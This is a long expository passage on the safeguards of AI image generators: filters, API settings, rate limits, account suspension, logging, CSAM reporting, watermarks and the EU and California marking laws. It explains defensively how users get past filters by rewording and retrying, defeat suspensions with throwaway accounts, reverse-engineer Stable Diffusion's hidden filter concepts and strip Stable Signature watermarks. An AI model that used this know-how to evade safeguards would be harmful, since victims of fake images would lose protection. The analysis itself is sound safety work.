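Some of these groups were small. The extremism results are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, and a true failure rate of up to about 7% could still produce no failures in 39 attempts. The sexual-content results are consistent with 193 prompts and one unsafe picture shown. OpenAI warns that the number of prompts varied by subject and that the automatic grading may contain mistakes.

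On the same test, the overall rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is nearly twice the 0.9% that OpenAI reported for Images 2.0 in April. The tests evidently differed, so comparing percentages across system cards is not a reliable way to track progress.

Every prompt in the test was an attempt to get a forbidden picture, so these figures don't measure the share of ordinary ChatGPT pictures that break the rules. If, hypothetically, one in 1,000 ordinary requests were like the test prompts, a million requests would include 1,000 such attempts, and about 11 would succeed. The real number depends on how many people try and how skilled they are, which the test can't measure.

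The test may understate the risk from a determined user, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while a person can reword a request after each refusal. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts are not independent, and the operator may suspend the account first. Filters are therefore much more useful when the operator can also notice repeated attempts.

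The test also contained no harmless prompts, so it can't measure how many legitimate requests the filters block, and a service that refused everything could get a perfect score.

### Updates and settings on hosted services

The operator of a hosted model can update a filter for all users on the same day. In April 2026, for instance, OpenAI described the first check in Images 2.0 as a set of safety classifiers, and by September a language model ran this check in Images 2.5. The operator can also keep the filter secret, because users receive only its decisions.

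The operator still decides how strict the filter should be. In 2022, Midjourney allowed pictures of prominent people while DALL-E 2 blocked them, although Midjourney and OpenAI each ran their own models.

With an API, the operator can share this choice with its business customers. OpenAI's customers choose between the settings `auto` and the looser `low`. OpenAI describes `auto` as limiting some content that may be unsuitable for younger people.

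Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux models, offers a finer scale. According to Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [flex]*, customers can set `safety_tolerance` from 0, the strictest, to 5, and the setting affects both input and output filters. The default is 2, and customers who want something looser than 5 have to ask the company. A help page from June 2026, Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, advises customers to try a higher value if the service blocks content that is appropriate for their purpose, which leaves them to decide what is appropriate, up to level 5.

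Adjustable filters make sense for a film studio that needs pictures of wounds, or a medical publisher that needs anatomy. One fixed setting would either block their work or be too loose for a children's app. But the person typing the prompt may be a customer of the business and have no say in the setting. If a business chooses a loose setting and does no checking of its own, all its users get weaker protection.

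API customers are also subject to changes they didn't choose. In *DALL-E API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the older DALL-E models had begun to reject innocent prompts such as "Angry teddy bears attack!" and did not accept the `low` setting. In another post, *API Issue*, a customer complained that the API on `low` blocked pictures that ChatGPT would make, although OpenAI had said when it introduced the setting that the API used the same safeguards as ChatGPT. These two complaints show how hard it is for a customer to tell a mistake from a change of policy, though not how common such problems are.

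When OpenAI blocks an API request, it may now tell the customer in the error message whether the problem was in the input or the output and give a broad category, such as violence or harassment. It does not include the classifier's own labels or scores.

### Filters that come with open weights

The filters supplied with newer open-weight models cover more than Stable Diffusion's, but they too work only while the operator keeps them. According to Unsloth's copy of the FLUX.2-dev documentation, the download includes input and output filters for sexual and similar content and for copyright or trademark infringement. The licence requires operators to use filters or have people review the pictures. Black Forest Labs may check on operators it knows about, but in practice these do not include people running the model at home.

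According to Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company's hosted services have filters for hate, violence and self-harm in addition to those that come with the weights. The filters that come with the weights may therefore leave gaps even when an operator keeps them, as Stable Diffusion's did with violence.

Updating a filter is also harder, because the developer can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people already have. Operators must install the new version themselves, and those who removed the old filter have little reason to do so.

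Black Forest Labs reports that tests with Cinder, an outside firm, suggested that standard filtering can nearly eliminate the remaining ways of getting NCII or CSAM out of its FLUX.2 models. The company gives no figure. The result is encouraging for companies that offer the models as a service, but it is little evidence of what happens when people run them without filters.

### Filters that other hosts add

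A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can put filters back, and it also decides how much choice to give its customers.

Replicate's *Safety checking* explains that the hosting company turns on an output filter for everyone who uses Flux or SDXL, a successor to Stable Diffusion, through its website. It does the same for all fine-tuned versions of these models. Output filters have an advantage here because they still check the images when someone has trained a model to make pictures that the original developer tried to prevent. API customers, however, can turn Replicate's filter off. Replicate justifies this by pointing to false positives and to customers who want to use their own filter.

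Eachlabs, another host, describes a similar switch in its *Safety Checker*. Customers can turn off the filter for sexual content on some models, but the child-safety rules always apply, and Eachlabs may refuse or report a request regardless of its settings.

| Service | Setting for API customers | Default | Can they turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `auto` or `low` | `auto` | No |
| Black Forest Labs | 0 (strictest) to 5 | 2 | Not with the published settings |
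| Replicate | On or off | On | Yes |
| Eachlabs | On or off, for some models | On | Yes, except for child-safety rules |

Larger companies add filters as well. Microsoft advertises built-in safety filters for the Flux models on its cloud service. For image models in its catalogue generally, Microsoft sets the filter's threshold to "low" by default, and customers can change it. At that setting, the filter blocks everything rated low or higher, so "low" means nearly the opposite of what it means at OpenAI. NVIDIA lists its own Cosmos guardrail in the terms for its hosted version of FLUX.2-klein, which suggests it doesn't rely on the developer's filter either.

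A service that runs an open-weight model can still filter effectively, but no single company sets a minimum level of filtering for every copy of the model. A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can set one, as OpenAI does by giving API customers no way to turn the filters off.

### Secret and documented filters

Stable Diffusion's filter came with its code, but the developers published the 17 concepts only as lists of numbers. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, documentation contributor natolambert wrote that this was meant "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter". The developers instead told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content.

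Keeping the concepts secret achieved very little. Rando and colleagues ran lists of likely words through the same CLIP model and looked for matches with the stored numbers. This took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone could rent for less than $1, and it recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. They later learned that LAION, one of the groups behind Stable Diffusion, had already published the concepts in a file that the filter's documentation didn't mention.

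Even perfect secrecy would have done little against misuse, because somebody who wanted explicit pictures could remove the filter without knowing what was on the list. The people who wanted the filter to work were the ones who needed the list. In the discussion of natolambert's text, one user asked for at least a broad description of what the filter detected besides nudity. It detected other sexual content but not violence.

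Rando and colleagues argue for documentation under every access mode, citing the long-standing computer security principle that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. They also want developers to publish an up-to-date list of known weaknesses and give outsiders a contact for reporting new ones. Their own study is good evidence for this, because having the code let them find and explain both the gap for violence and the false positives for Trump.

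The principle that a system should stay secure even if its design is public fits hosted filters less well than encryption. An encryption method can be public because its security depends on a secret key, which the user can change, but an image filter has no such key. If an operator published the complete filter, people could test unlimited pictures against it on their own computers and send a request only once they expected it to pass. With a secret filter, they have to experiment on the operator's servers, where attempts cost money and may get them banned. Secrecy makes attacks slower and easier to notice, but it doesn't make a hosted filter secure.

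Keeping filters secret causes problems on hosted services too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a filter has a gap, treats some people differently or blocks legitimate political pictures. Customers can't plan around the filter either, as the complaints about OpenAI's API suggest.

An operator can say which subjects its filters cover and how often they wrongly block or allow requests, without releasing the classifier or its exact thresholds. OpenAI does part of this by reporting results by subject and giving broad reasons for blocked API requests. It could also report the share of harmless requests it blocks, which would reveal little to an attacker. Operators can also fix a weakness before announcing it, as software companies often do.

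## Accounts, logs and rate limits

A filter checks one request at a time, but an operator that ties requests to an account can also see what the same user asked for before. That history is often more informative than any single prompt. A user who has one request for a violent picture blocked may have been clumsily trying to make a film poster, but if they reword it forty times within an hour, they are probably trying to get past the filter.

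For each request, a hosted service can record the account, the time, the prompt, any uploaded pictures, the result and the filters' decisions. Software or staff can review these records later, taking longer than the few seconds a user will wait for a picture. When the operator learns of a new kind of misuse, it can also search old records for accounts that the filters missed.

Microsoft describes two parts of the abuse monitoring on Azure OpenAI, its paid service for accessing OpenAI's models. Classifiers sort prompts and outputs by type and severity of harm. Other software then looks for suspicious patterns in each customer's usage, using the classifiers' results as one signal. OpenAI does something similar to detect biological misuse of ChatGPT Images 2.5. The model that blocks images also supplies signals for later account reviews.

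Patterns can also be misleading, since a horror illustrator may trigger the same filter every day, and a researcher who tests a filter for gaps looks much like someone who wants to exploit them. Operators therefore often start with a warning. According to Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?*, an NPR story from July 2022, DALL-E 2 refused forbidden prompts and warned users that repeated attempts could lead to suspension.

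### What OpenAI found in the DALL-E 2 preview

*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022), which OpenAI published on 18 May 2022, about a month into the preview, reported that users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible.

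Together, these percentages imply fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* instead applied them to all 3 million images and reported 450 violations. That doesn't follow, because OpenAI did not say how many images users had downloaded or shared. If users had downloaded or shared one in ten, reviewers would have confirmed fewer than about 45 violations. The images that users never downloaded or shared may also have included violations, which the percentages don't count.

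The low rate is weak evidence about how the general public would behave. OpenAI had chosen the first users, its filters had stopped some forbidden requests, and it had asked users not to share photorealistic pictures with faces. Its monitoring could also miss violations.

About 70% of the flags were wrong, but even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are very rare. Suppose 15 of every 100,000 pictures break the rules and a detector catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 35 of the others, 70% of its flags will be false alarms. Human review was therefore essential, because if OpenAI had closed an account for every flag, most of the closures would have been mistakes.

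OpenAI also kept the preview small, and hoped to admit more than 1,000 new users a week once it had more confidence in its safety system. Each user could make up to 50 images a day, although according to Michigan Public, this cap was meant to limit the load on OpenAI's servers. A thousand new users could therefore add at most 50,000 images a day. Even if they had shared every image, reviewers would have had fewer than 25 extra flagged images a day to check at the reported rate.

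### How a rate limit works

A daily cap is easy to understand, but it lets users spend their whole allowance in one burst. Many services use a method called a token bucket, which allows short bursts and limits the average rate. (A token here is permission to make one request, unlike the pieces of text that language models process.)

Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to $B$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens per minute. If the bucket held $b$ tokens after the last request, then $t$ minutes later it holds

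$$\min(B,\; b + rt)$$

Each request uses one token, and the service refuses the request if the account has no tokens left. An account can therefore make at most $B + rT$ requests in any period of $T$ minutes.

Suppose an image service uses buckets that hold 10 tokens and gain one every six minutes:

| Time | Tokens available | Requests | Result | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 10 | 8 | All accepted | 2 |
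| 12:12 | 4 | 6 | 4 accepted, 2 refused | 0 |
| 12:18 | 1 | 1 | Accepted | 0 |
| 14:00 | 10 | 0 | None needed | 10 |

Between 12:18 and 14:00 there is time for 17 new tokens, but the bucket holds only 10. At one picture per request, this account can make up to 250 pictures on its first day and an average of 240 a day after that. A million pictures would take more than 11 years.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the token bucket used to limit requests to the API for Claude, the company's family of language models. Anthropic sets limits for each customer organisation, and may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. New customers may start with lower limits while they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. A separate limit restricts how quickly a customer's usage can grow. This might also slow down someone using a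 key stolen from a customer with little traffic, though Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

Rate limits work well against bulk production, such as flooding a website with fake pictures. They don't prevent a single harmful image, such as a convincing fake nude of a classmate, because one request is far below the limit.

Repeated probing of a filter falls somewhere in between. The 100 attempts that gave a two-thirds chance of success in the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.5 example would take nine hours with the bucket above, which would inconvenience an attacker but do little to stop one.

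The delay is much more useful if the operator also suspends accounts. Imagine that it does so after five blocked requests. With the results of OpenAI's test, 21.9% of prompts blocked and 1.09% successful, a user would reach the fifth block after about 23 attempts on average. The chance of getting a forbidden picture before then is

$$1 - \left(\frac{0.219}{0.219 + 0.0109}\right)^5 \approx 22\%$$

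The threshold of five is invented, and the calculation again assumes that attempts are independent. But it shows how suspension can make the same filter considerably more effective. Suspending people after the first block would reduce the chance to about 5%, but it would also lock out many people whose harmless requests the filter had misjudged.

### Throwaway accounts and identity checks

A suspended user can open another account. If the user goes through five accounts in turn, the 22% chance in the example rises to about 70%. Suspensions and rate limits are therefore only as effective as the obstacles to signing up again.

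Midjourney stopped offering free trials in March 2023. Gizmodo reported that its chief executive, David Holz, blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". The Express Tribune's *AI image generator Midjourney halts free trials* (2023) quotes him attributing the halt to "massive amounts of people making throwaway accounts to get free images". Many people assumed that the reason was the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a stylish jacket that had recently gone viral, and the Express Tribune article's subheading also gives that explanation.

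Holz's explanation seems more likely, because people who wanted to make fakes could still subscribe. Midjourney had first tried requiring an active email address, but Holz said this "wasn't enough", according to TechBriefly (2023). The cheapest subscription cost $10 a month, so five throwaway accounts would cost $50, which would deter people who wanted free pictures much more than someone determined to harm a particular person.

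OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for API customers, recommends that their users generally register and log in, perhaps through an existing Google, LinkedIn or Facebook account, and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. Each step makes a new account harder to get and a user easier to trace. It also shuts out some legitimate users, such as people without a credit card, and leaves the company with more personal information to protect.

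### Who is behind an API request

An API customer's software sends every request with an API key, a secret code that identifies the business but not the user who typed the prompt. OpenAI may therefore struggle to identify one abusive user among thousands, and if it suspends the customer, all of those users lose access.

OpenAI recommends that its customers send a scrambled identifier for each user. Customers make it by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that two requests came from the same person without learning who it is. Somebody with a list of email addresses could still identify users by hashing each address and looking for matches, unless the customer had mixed in a secret value before hashing.

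OpenAI says that on its API for language models, it blocks a user's identifier if it is highly confident that the user has violated its policy. It currently applies these blocks to suspicious biological or chemical activity and has no way to unblock an identifier. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI's Images API accepts the same identifiers, so OpenAI could treat image users in a similar way.

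But identifiers are optional, and the operator has to trust the customer to assign them properly. A careless customer might give a user a new identifier at every visit, and a dishonest one could invent identifiers to make one person's requests look as if they came from many people. OpenAI also reminds customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, because it can't do this for them.

Honest customers have a good reason to send user identifiers with their requests. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers, warns that requests without an identifier all share one identity when they reach the provider, so if one person triggers a block, it can affect the customer's whole account. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* explains that the company's detection of potentially abusive users relies on the user information that customers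 send.

Customers have to do some of the enforcement themselves, because only they know their users. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells customers to link every upload to a user and to consider permanent bans for people who try to break the rules on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It also suggests using email addresses and device identifiers to recognise people who come back after a ban.

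### Stolen keys at Microsoft

An API key identifies a customer only if nobody else has it. According to the complaint described in ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were using its customers' Azure OpenAI keys to make illicit content. The customers had left the keys publicly exposed online.

Microsoft says the first case involved one stolen key and sexualised images of celebrities. Staff revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. The company connected the activity to a network it calls Storm-2139, which allegedly made thousands of abusive images and sold access to others. Investigators analysed thousands of prompts and concluded that the users had set out to make prohibited pictures. Provenance metadata, which Microsoft attaches to pictures made with its AI, helped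 establish where many of the images came from.

The prompts and images showed what the network was doing, but the keys could be traced only to the customers who had lost them, so Microsoft needed other evidence to find the people responsible. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed defendants in a US federal court, and the court allowed it to seize a website the network relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members began blaming one another after the court papers became public in January, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February the company named four defendants, whom it located in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

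Masada adds in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. All this is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate what Microsoft learned from its logs from what it found elsewhere. For example, the network's software had also saved images to a computer in Virginia. Microsoft could start by revoking a key only because the network used a model on Microsoft's servers rather than a downloaded one.

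### Reports to the authorities

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM when they become aware of it on their services. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. OpenAI says its reports may contain the material itself and information about the user and the child.

OpenAI made 75,027 such reports in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or picture, and it sends further reports when it learns more about a serious case, so these figures don't show the number of offenders. They also combine pictures that a model generated with pictures that users uploaded. Better detection or more users could explain part of the increase.

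A report is much more useful if the operator knows something about the user. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies more than half of whose reports lacked enough information to locate the offence. They include xAI and Invoke AI, which both offer image generation. Without a location, NCMEC can't refer a case to the right local police force. NCMEC says xAI's reports had improved significantly by early 2026.

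Some reports do not involve a user. Amazon filed about 380,000 reports marked "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that they came from Amazon's scans of its training data for known abuse images. None concerned AI-generated material, although many people took them as evidence of a surge in AI-generated CSAM. Amazon said that a high percentage were false positives. The reporting form has a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies also tick for generated pictures, prompts and uploads.

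### The privacy cost

Logs also contain the requests of users who have done nothing wrong, and these can be very personal. Michigan Public mentions surgeons who used DALL-E 2 to show patients what their bodies might look like after an operation. People also upload photographs of friends and children who never agreed to it. Anything a company stores can leak, and reviewers may look at private pictures because of a false alarm. Most flags in the DALL-E 2 preview were false alarms.

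Governments can also ask for the data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service as large as ChatGPT, but someone who writes prompts about a banned political movement may reasonably worry about such requests.

Operators can limit the risk by deleting logs quickly. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs may include prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Some customers can get approval to exclude their content from the logs. Under the strictest arrangement, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them, as ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI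 still catch harmful use?* explains. Even then, OpenAI keeps images flagged as potential CSAM for human review and reporting. It has also announced Private Safety Processing, a system intended to strengthen safeguards while customers keep control of their information.

Filters don't need a permanent record of requests. Microsoft says Azure OpenAI's filters check requests without storing them. Its separate abuse monitoring, it says, may save a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs for human review if it detects a possible violation.

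Saving only suspicious material seems a sensible compromise, but shorter retention makes some abuse harder to detect. Thirty days of logs are enough to notice forty attempts in one evening, but if someone tries only twice a month, the attempts may look like unrelated accidents. An operator could delete the prompts and keep only a count of blocked requests for longer. This would protect privacy better, but neither a reviewer nor a suspended user could then check whether the blocks had been mistakes.

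The company behind an app decides whether to ask for Zero Data Retention, often without input from the people who type the prompts. If the provider grants the request, the company takes on most of the responsibility for spotting repeated abuse.

### What replaces logs for downloaded weights

Running a model locally gives users much stronger privacy. A surgeon with a downloaded model can keep a patient's photograph on the hospital's own computer, where no outside reviewer will see it. But the developer also can't see repeated attempts to generate a prohibited image, and has no account to suspend. Black Forest Labs lists its reporting relationship with NCMEC among the measures for its hosted services, where it can see what users make.

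The only rate limit is the speed of the graphics card. A card that takes five seconds per picture can make 17,280 a day, 72 times as many as the account in the earlier example.

Developers often know how many times people have downloaded a model. Black Forest Labs says that its founding team contributed three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because a server can download the model every time it starts and people can pass copies to one another without adding to the count. OpenAI could say what share of downloaded or shared DALL-E 2 pictures it had flagged, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many pictures people have made with it or how many were harmful.

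Black Forest Labs also watches the open developer community for misuse, runs an email hotline, and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. These methods can find a public site that sells fake nudes, but they will usually miss someone who makes such pictures at home and shows them to a few friends, unless a victim or witness comes forward. The police may then find the pictures, and perhaps the prompts, on the user's computer, but they need a suspect before they can search it.

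## Watermarks and provenance metadata

Filters and logs can do little once a picture has left the service that made it. A watermark or provenance metadata can stay with the picture, so a newspaper, a social media site or a victim can later find out where it came from. These marks don't prevent anyone from making a harmful picture, and they help only if they are still there when someone checks.

Software can mark an image by attaching a record to the file, altering the finished image, putting a pattern in the starting noise, or using a decoder whose weights produce the mark.

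### Records attached to the file

C2PA, the main standard for provenance metadata, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. A generator that follows the standard does roughly this:

1. It writes down facts about the picture, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short string that changes if the data changes.
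3. It signs the facts and the hash with a secret key that belongs to the operator.
4. It stores the signed record in the file.

A checker uses the operator's public certificate to confirm the signature, then computes the hash again to see whether the image still matches the record. Nobody can write a valid OpenAI record without OpenAI's key. People who run a model at home can sign their images with their own key, but a stranger has little reason to trust that key.

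Such a record is hard to forge but easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots can all remove or break the metadata. The operator has to add the record, and every program that later handles the file has to preserve it.

### Signals in the finished image

An invisible watermark changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, but a detector can read it. The sample script for the original Stable Diffusion hid the 136-bit text "StableDiffusionV1" in each picture. The text was the same for every user and every picture, so it could identify the software but not the user or the particular run.

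SynthID, from Google DeepMind, also works on the finished image. One neural network adds a faint signal and another learns to find it, even after common edits such as cropping and compression. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal et al., 2025) reports that Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

As with output filters, the operator decides whether the marking program runs, so the default settings of local software are important.

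### Patterns in the starting noise

The Tree-Ring method (Wen, Kirchenbauer et al., *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, 2023) embeds a watermark in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. It adjusts the noise so that its frequencies contain a pattern of concentric rings, and the model then generates the image as usual. To check an image, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings.

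Watermarking a picture by generating it from marked noise needs no extra training, and the pattern can survive cropping and rotation fairly well because it affects the whole picture. But the operator has to choose the marked noise, and someone who runs the model at home can start from ordinary noise, as most software already does. Detection also requires the model, so only the operator of a closed model can check its pictures.

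### Marks in the decoder's weights

Stable Signature is the only one of these methods in which the mark comes with the download. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, first trained a network called an extractor to read 48 hidden bits from a picture. They then fine-tuned the image model's decoder so that the extractor would find the same chosen 48 bits in everything the decoder produced. The training made this quantity small:

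$$L = L_m\big(W(D_m(z)),\, m\big) + \lambda\, L_i\big(D_m(z),\, D(z)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the compressed picture, $D$ the original decoder, $D_m$ the marked one, $W$ the extractor and $m$ the chosen bits. The first term penalises wrong bits, the second penalises visible differences from the original decoder's picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This fine-tuning took about a minute on one graphics card.

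The developer does this once, before release. The decoder then marks users' pictures automatically, perhaps without their knowledge. A developer could also give each business customer a decoder that embeds different bits, which would help identify the source of a leaked copy.

| Mark | Who must cooperate for it to appear | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Operator, then every program that handles the file | The signer's public certificate |
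| Stable Diffusion's original watermark | Operator | Public software |
| SynthID | Operator, with access to Google's technology | Access to a SynthID detector |
| Tree-Ring | Operator | The secret pattern and the model |
| Stable Signature | Developer; the user must leave the decoder alone | The extractor and the chosen bits |

### How a detector counts matching bits

Editing can damage some bits of a watermark, so a detector usually accepts a partial match. The threshold for a match has to account for chance, because about half the bits will match in a picture with no watermark.

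If a detector reads $n$ bits, and each bit of an unmarked picture is as likely to match as not, the chance of at least $k$ matches is

$$P(M \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

An unmarked picture matches, on average, 24 bits of a 48-bit watermark. Suppose the detector finds 41 matches. Of the roughly 281 trillion possible 48-bit combinations, 87,825,941 match the watermark in at least 41 places, so about one in 3.2 million unmarked pictures would match this closely by chance.

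The operator has to decide how many matches count as a detection. The table compares four thresholds. The last column assumes that editing has given each bit of a marked picture a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Share of damaged marked pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 359,000 | 99.9% |
| 40 | 1,650 | 95% |
| 41 | 312 | 90% |
| 45 | 0.07 | 28% |

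A social media site that scans a billion pictures might reasonably choose a threshold of 41. A court that examines one picture could accept a lower threshold, though it would probably want other evidence.

False alarms also become more likely when the detector compares a picture with many signatures. If a developer has given each of 1,000 customers a different signature, the chance that an unmarked picture matches one of them in at least 41 places rises to about one in 3,200.

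The formula assumes that the bits extracted from unmarked pictures behave like independent coin tosses. This isn't guaranteed for real pictures, so Fernandez and colleagues adjusted their extractor to make its output fit the assumption more closely. They reported that it recognised more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false alarm rate below one in a million.

The formula applies to marks made of bits. Tree-Ring's detector measures how close the estimated noise is to the expected pattern and calculates how often a match that close would occur by chance. C2PA relies on a signature, which a checker either can or can't verify.

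### What happens when users fine-tune a marked model

A watermark built into the decoder should survive much of the fine-tuning that hobbyists do, because DreamBooth and LoRA usually modify the denoising network and leave the decoder unchanged.

Fernandez and colleagues found that deliberately retraining the decoder could weaken the Stable Signature mark, although this also made the pictures worse. A year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) that they could remove the mark with little loss of quality. Stable Signature therefore seems useful mainly for marking pictures made by people who won't try to remove the mark.

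Developers can also embed a watermark in a diffusion model's denoising network, but ordinary fine-tuning changes that network and can weaken the watermark. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report that a model tends to lose a watermark it learned earlier as it adapts to a new task. They trained a model to keep the watermark separate from what it had learned about objects and styles, and the watermark then survived customisation much better.

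SleeperMark's signal appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A developer who suspects that a website is running its model without permission can send a prompt with the trigger and examine the result. This test doesn't help a journalist who has only a picture, because whoever made it almost certainly didn't use the trigger.

Results for text models are no more encouraging. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) tested existing watermarks against common changes to downloaded language models, including fine-tuning and merging one model with another, and concluded that the existing methods were not durable. Users make these changes for ordinary reasons rather than to attack the watermark. The finding doesn't settle the matter for image models, since text is in some respects harder to mark than pictures.

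Weak watermarks in a model's weights can still help researchers. Casper and colleagues list model provenance among the open technical problems for open-weight models, partly because it could help people study where models spread and how they are used. A watermark that survives in half of all copies would be informative for that purpose, but much less useful for identifying the origin of a particular picture.

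### What OpenAI and Black Forest Labs mark in 2026

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in 2024. In May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The two methods complement each other because metadata can hold more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

OpenAI extended SynthID to supported audio in July and announced in October that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the EU. API customers get both marks on supported images, so a business building an app on OpenAI's model doesn't have to add its own. Coverage still varies with the product, the file type and how the user exports the file, according to an OpenAI help page.

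OpenAI also runs a public checker, which it describes as looking for signs that its tools "processed" a file. The word is sensible because if someone uploads a genuine photograph and has ChatGPT remove a lamp post, the result may have OpenAI's marks even though most of what it shows is real. The marks also don't identify who made the picture or establish that a caption is true.

The checker detects only OpenAI's marks, so a negative result doesn't show whether a picture came from Google's or Midjourney's models. People who find a suspicious picture may have to try several checkers, and some generators have no checker.

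Black Forest Labs offers both hosted services and open-weight models. It adds provenance metadata to the images generated on its hosted services. In the repositories for its open-weight models, it links to C2PA so that other developers can add the metadata themselves. The company can't do much more than this with metadata. It could in principle train a watermark into the decoder, but its list of safeguards doesn't mention one.

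A hosting company that uses the open weights can sign pictures with its own key. The provenance metadata then identifies the host, which may be more useful to an investigator than the developer's name because the host may have logs.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way that lets others detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account costs and the state of the art.

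This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. That period has ended, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June. The code has one section on marking and detection by providers and another on labelling by deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has been formally found adequate. That should make following it a safer way to comply, though companies may still choose another. OpenAI cites its commitments under the code when explaining why it wants to mark text.

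These rules are easy to apply to a hosted service because the provider controls the software that makes and delivers each picture. A company that builds an app from someone else's open weights and offers it under its own name would normally count as the app's provider and have to mark its output.

The marking duty is harder to apply to published weights. The Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its rules, but not from Article 50, so an open-source image generator is not excused from marking. However, Article 50(2) applies to AI *systems*, and under the Act's introductory text, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer who publishes only a weights file could therefore argue that the duty belongs to whoever adds the interface. That argument looks much weaker if the download includes a program that generates pictures.

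Home users have few duties under any reading of the EU AI Act. The Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who turns off the watermark for a private joke isn't breaking Article 50, although publishing the picture may break other laws.

### California's marking law

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and has amended it several times. AB 853 postponed the law's start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other kinds of companies. SB 1000 rewrote much of the law on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

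California's original law covered generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. That threshold suited websites much better than downloaded models, whose users the developer can't count. SB 1000 removed the threshold, and according to the text published by the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters (2026), the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state.

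Such a provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the provider and the version of the system, give the time and date, include a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content. It can link to a permanent web page for some of this information. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove.

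The watermarks that come with downloaded weights meet these requirements poorly. Stable Signature puts the same 48 bits in every picture from a given decoder, so it can't supply a time or a different identifier for each picture. A program that runs after generation could supply both, but a home user can switch it off. Developers of open-weight models will probably rely on the phrase "technically feasible", whose scope is not yet clear.

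SB 1000 also requires a free public tool for checking the disclosures. Providers may limit access to the tool to prevent misuse, which makes sense for the same reason as keeping a hosted filter secret. The tool generally can't reveal personal information, but an operator that has kept its logs could still use the unique identifier to find the picture in them.

#### Companies that license a model

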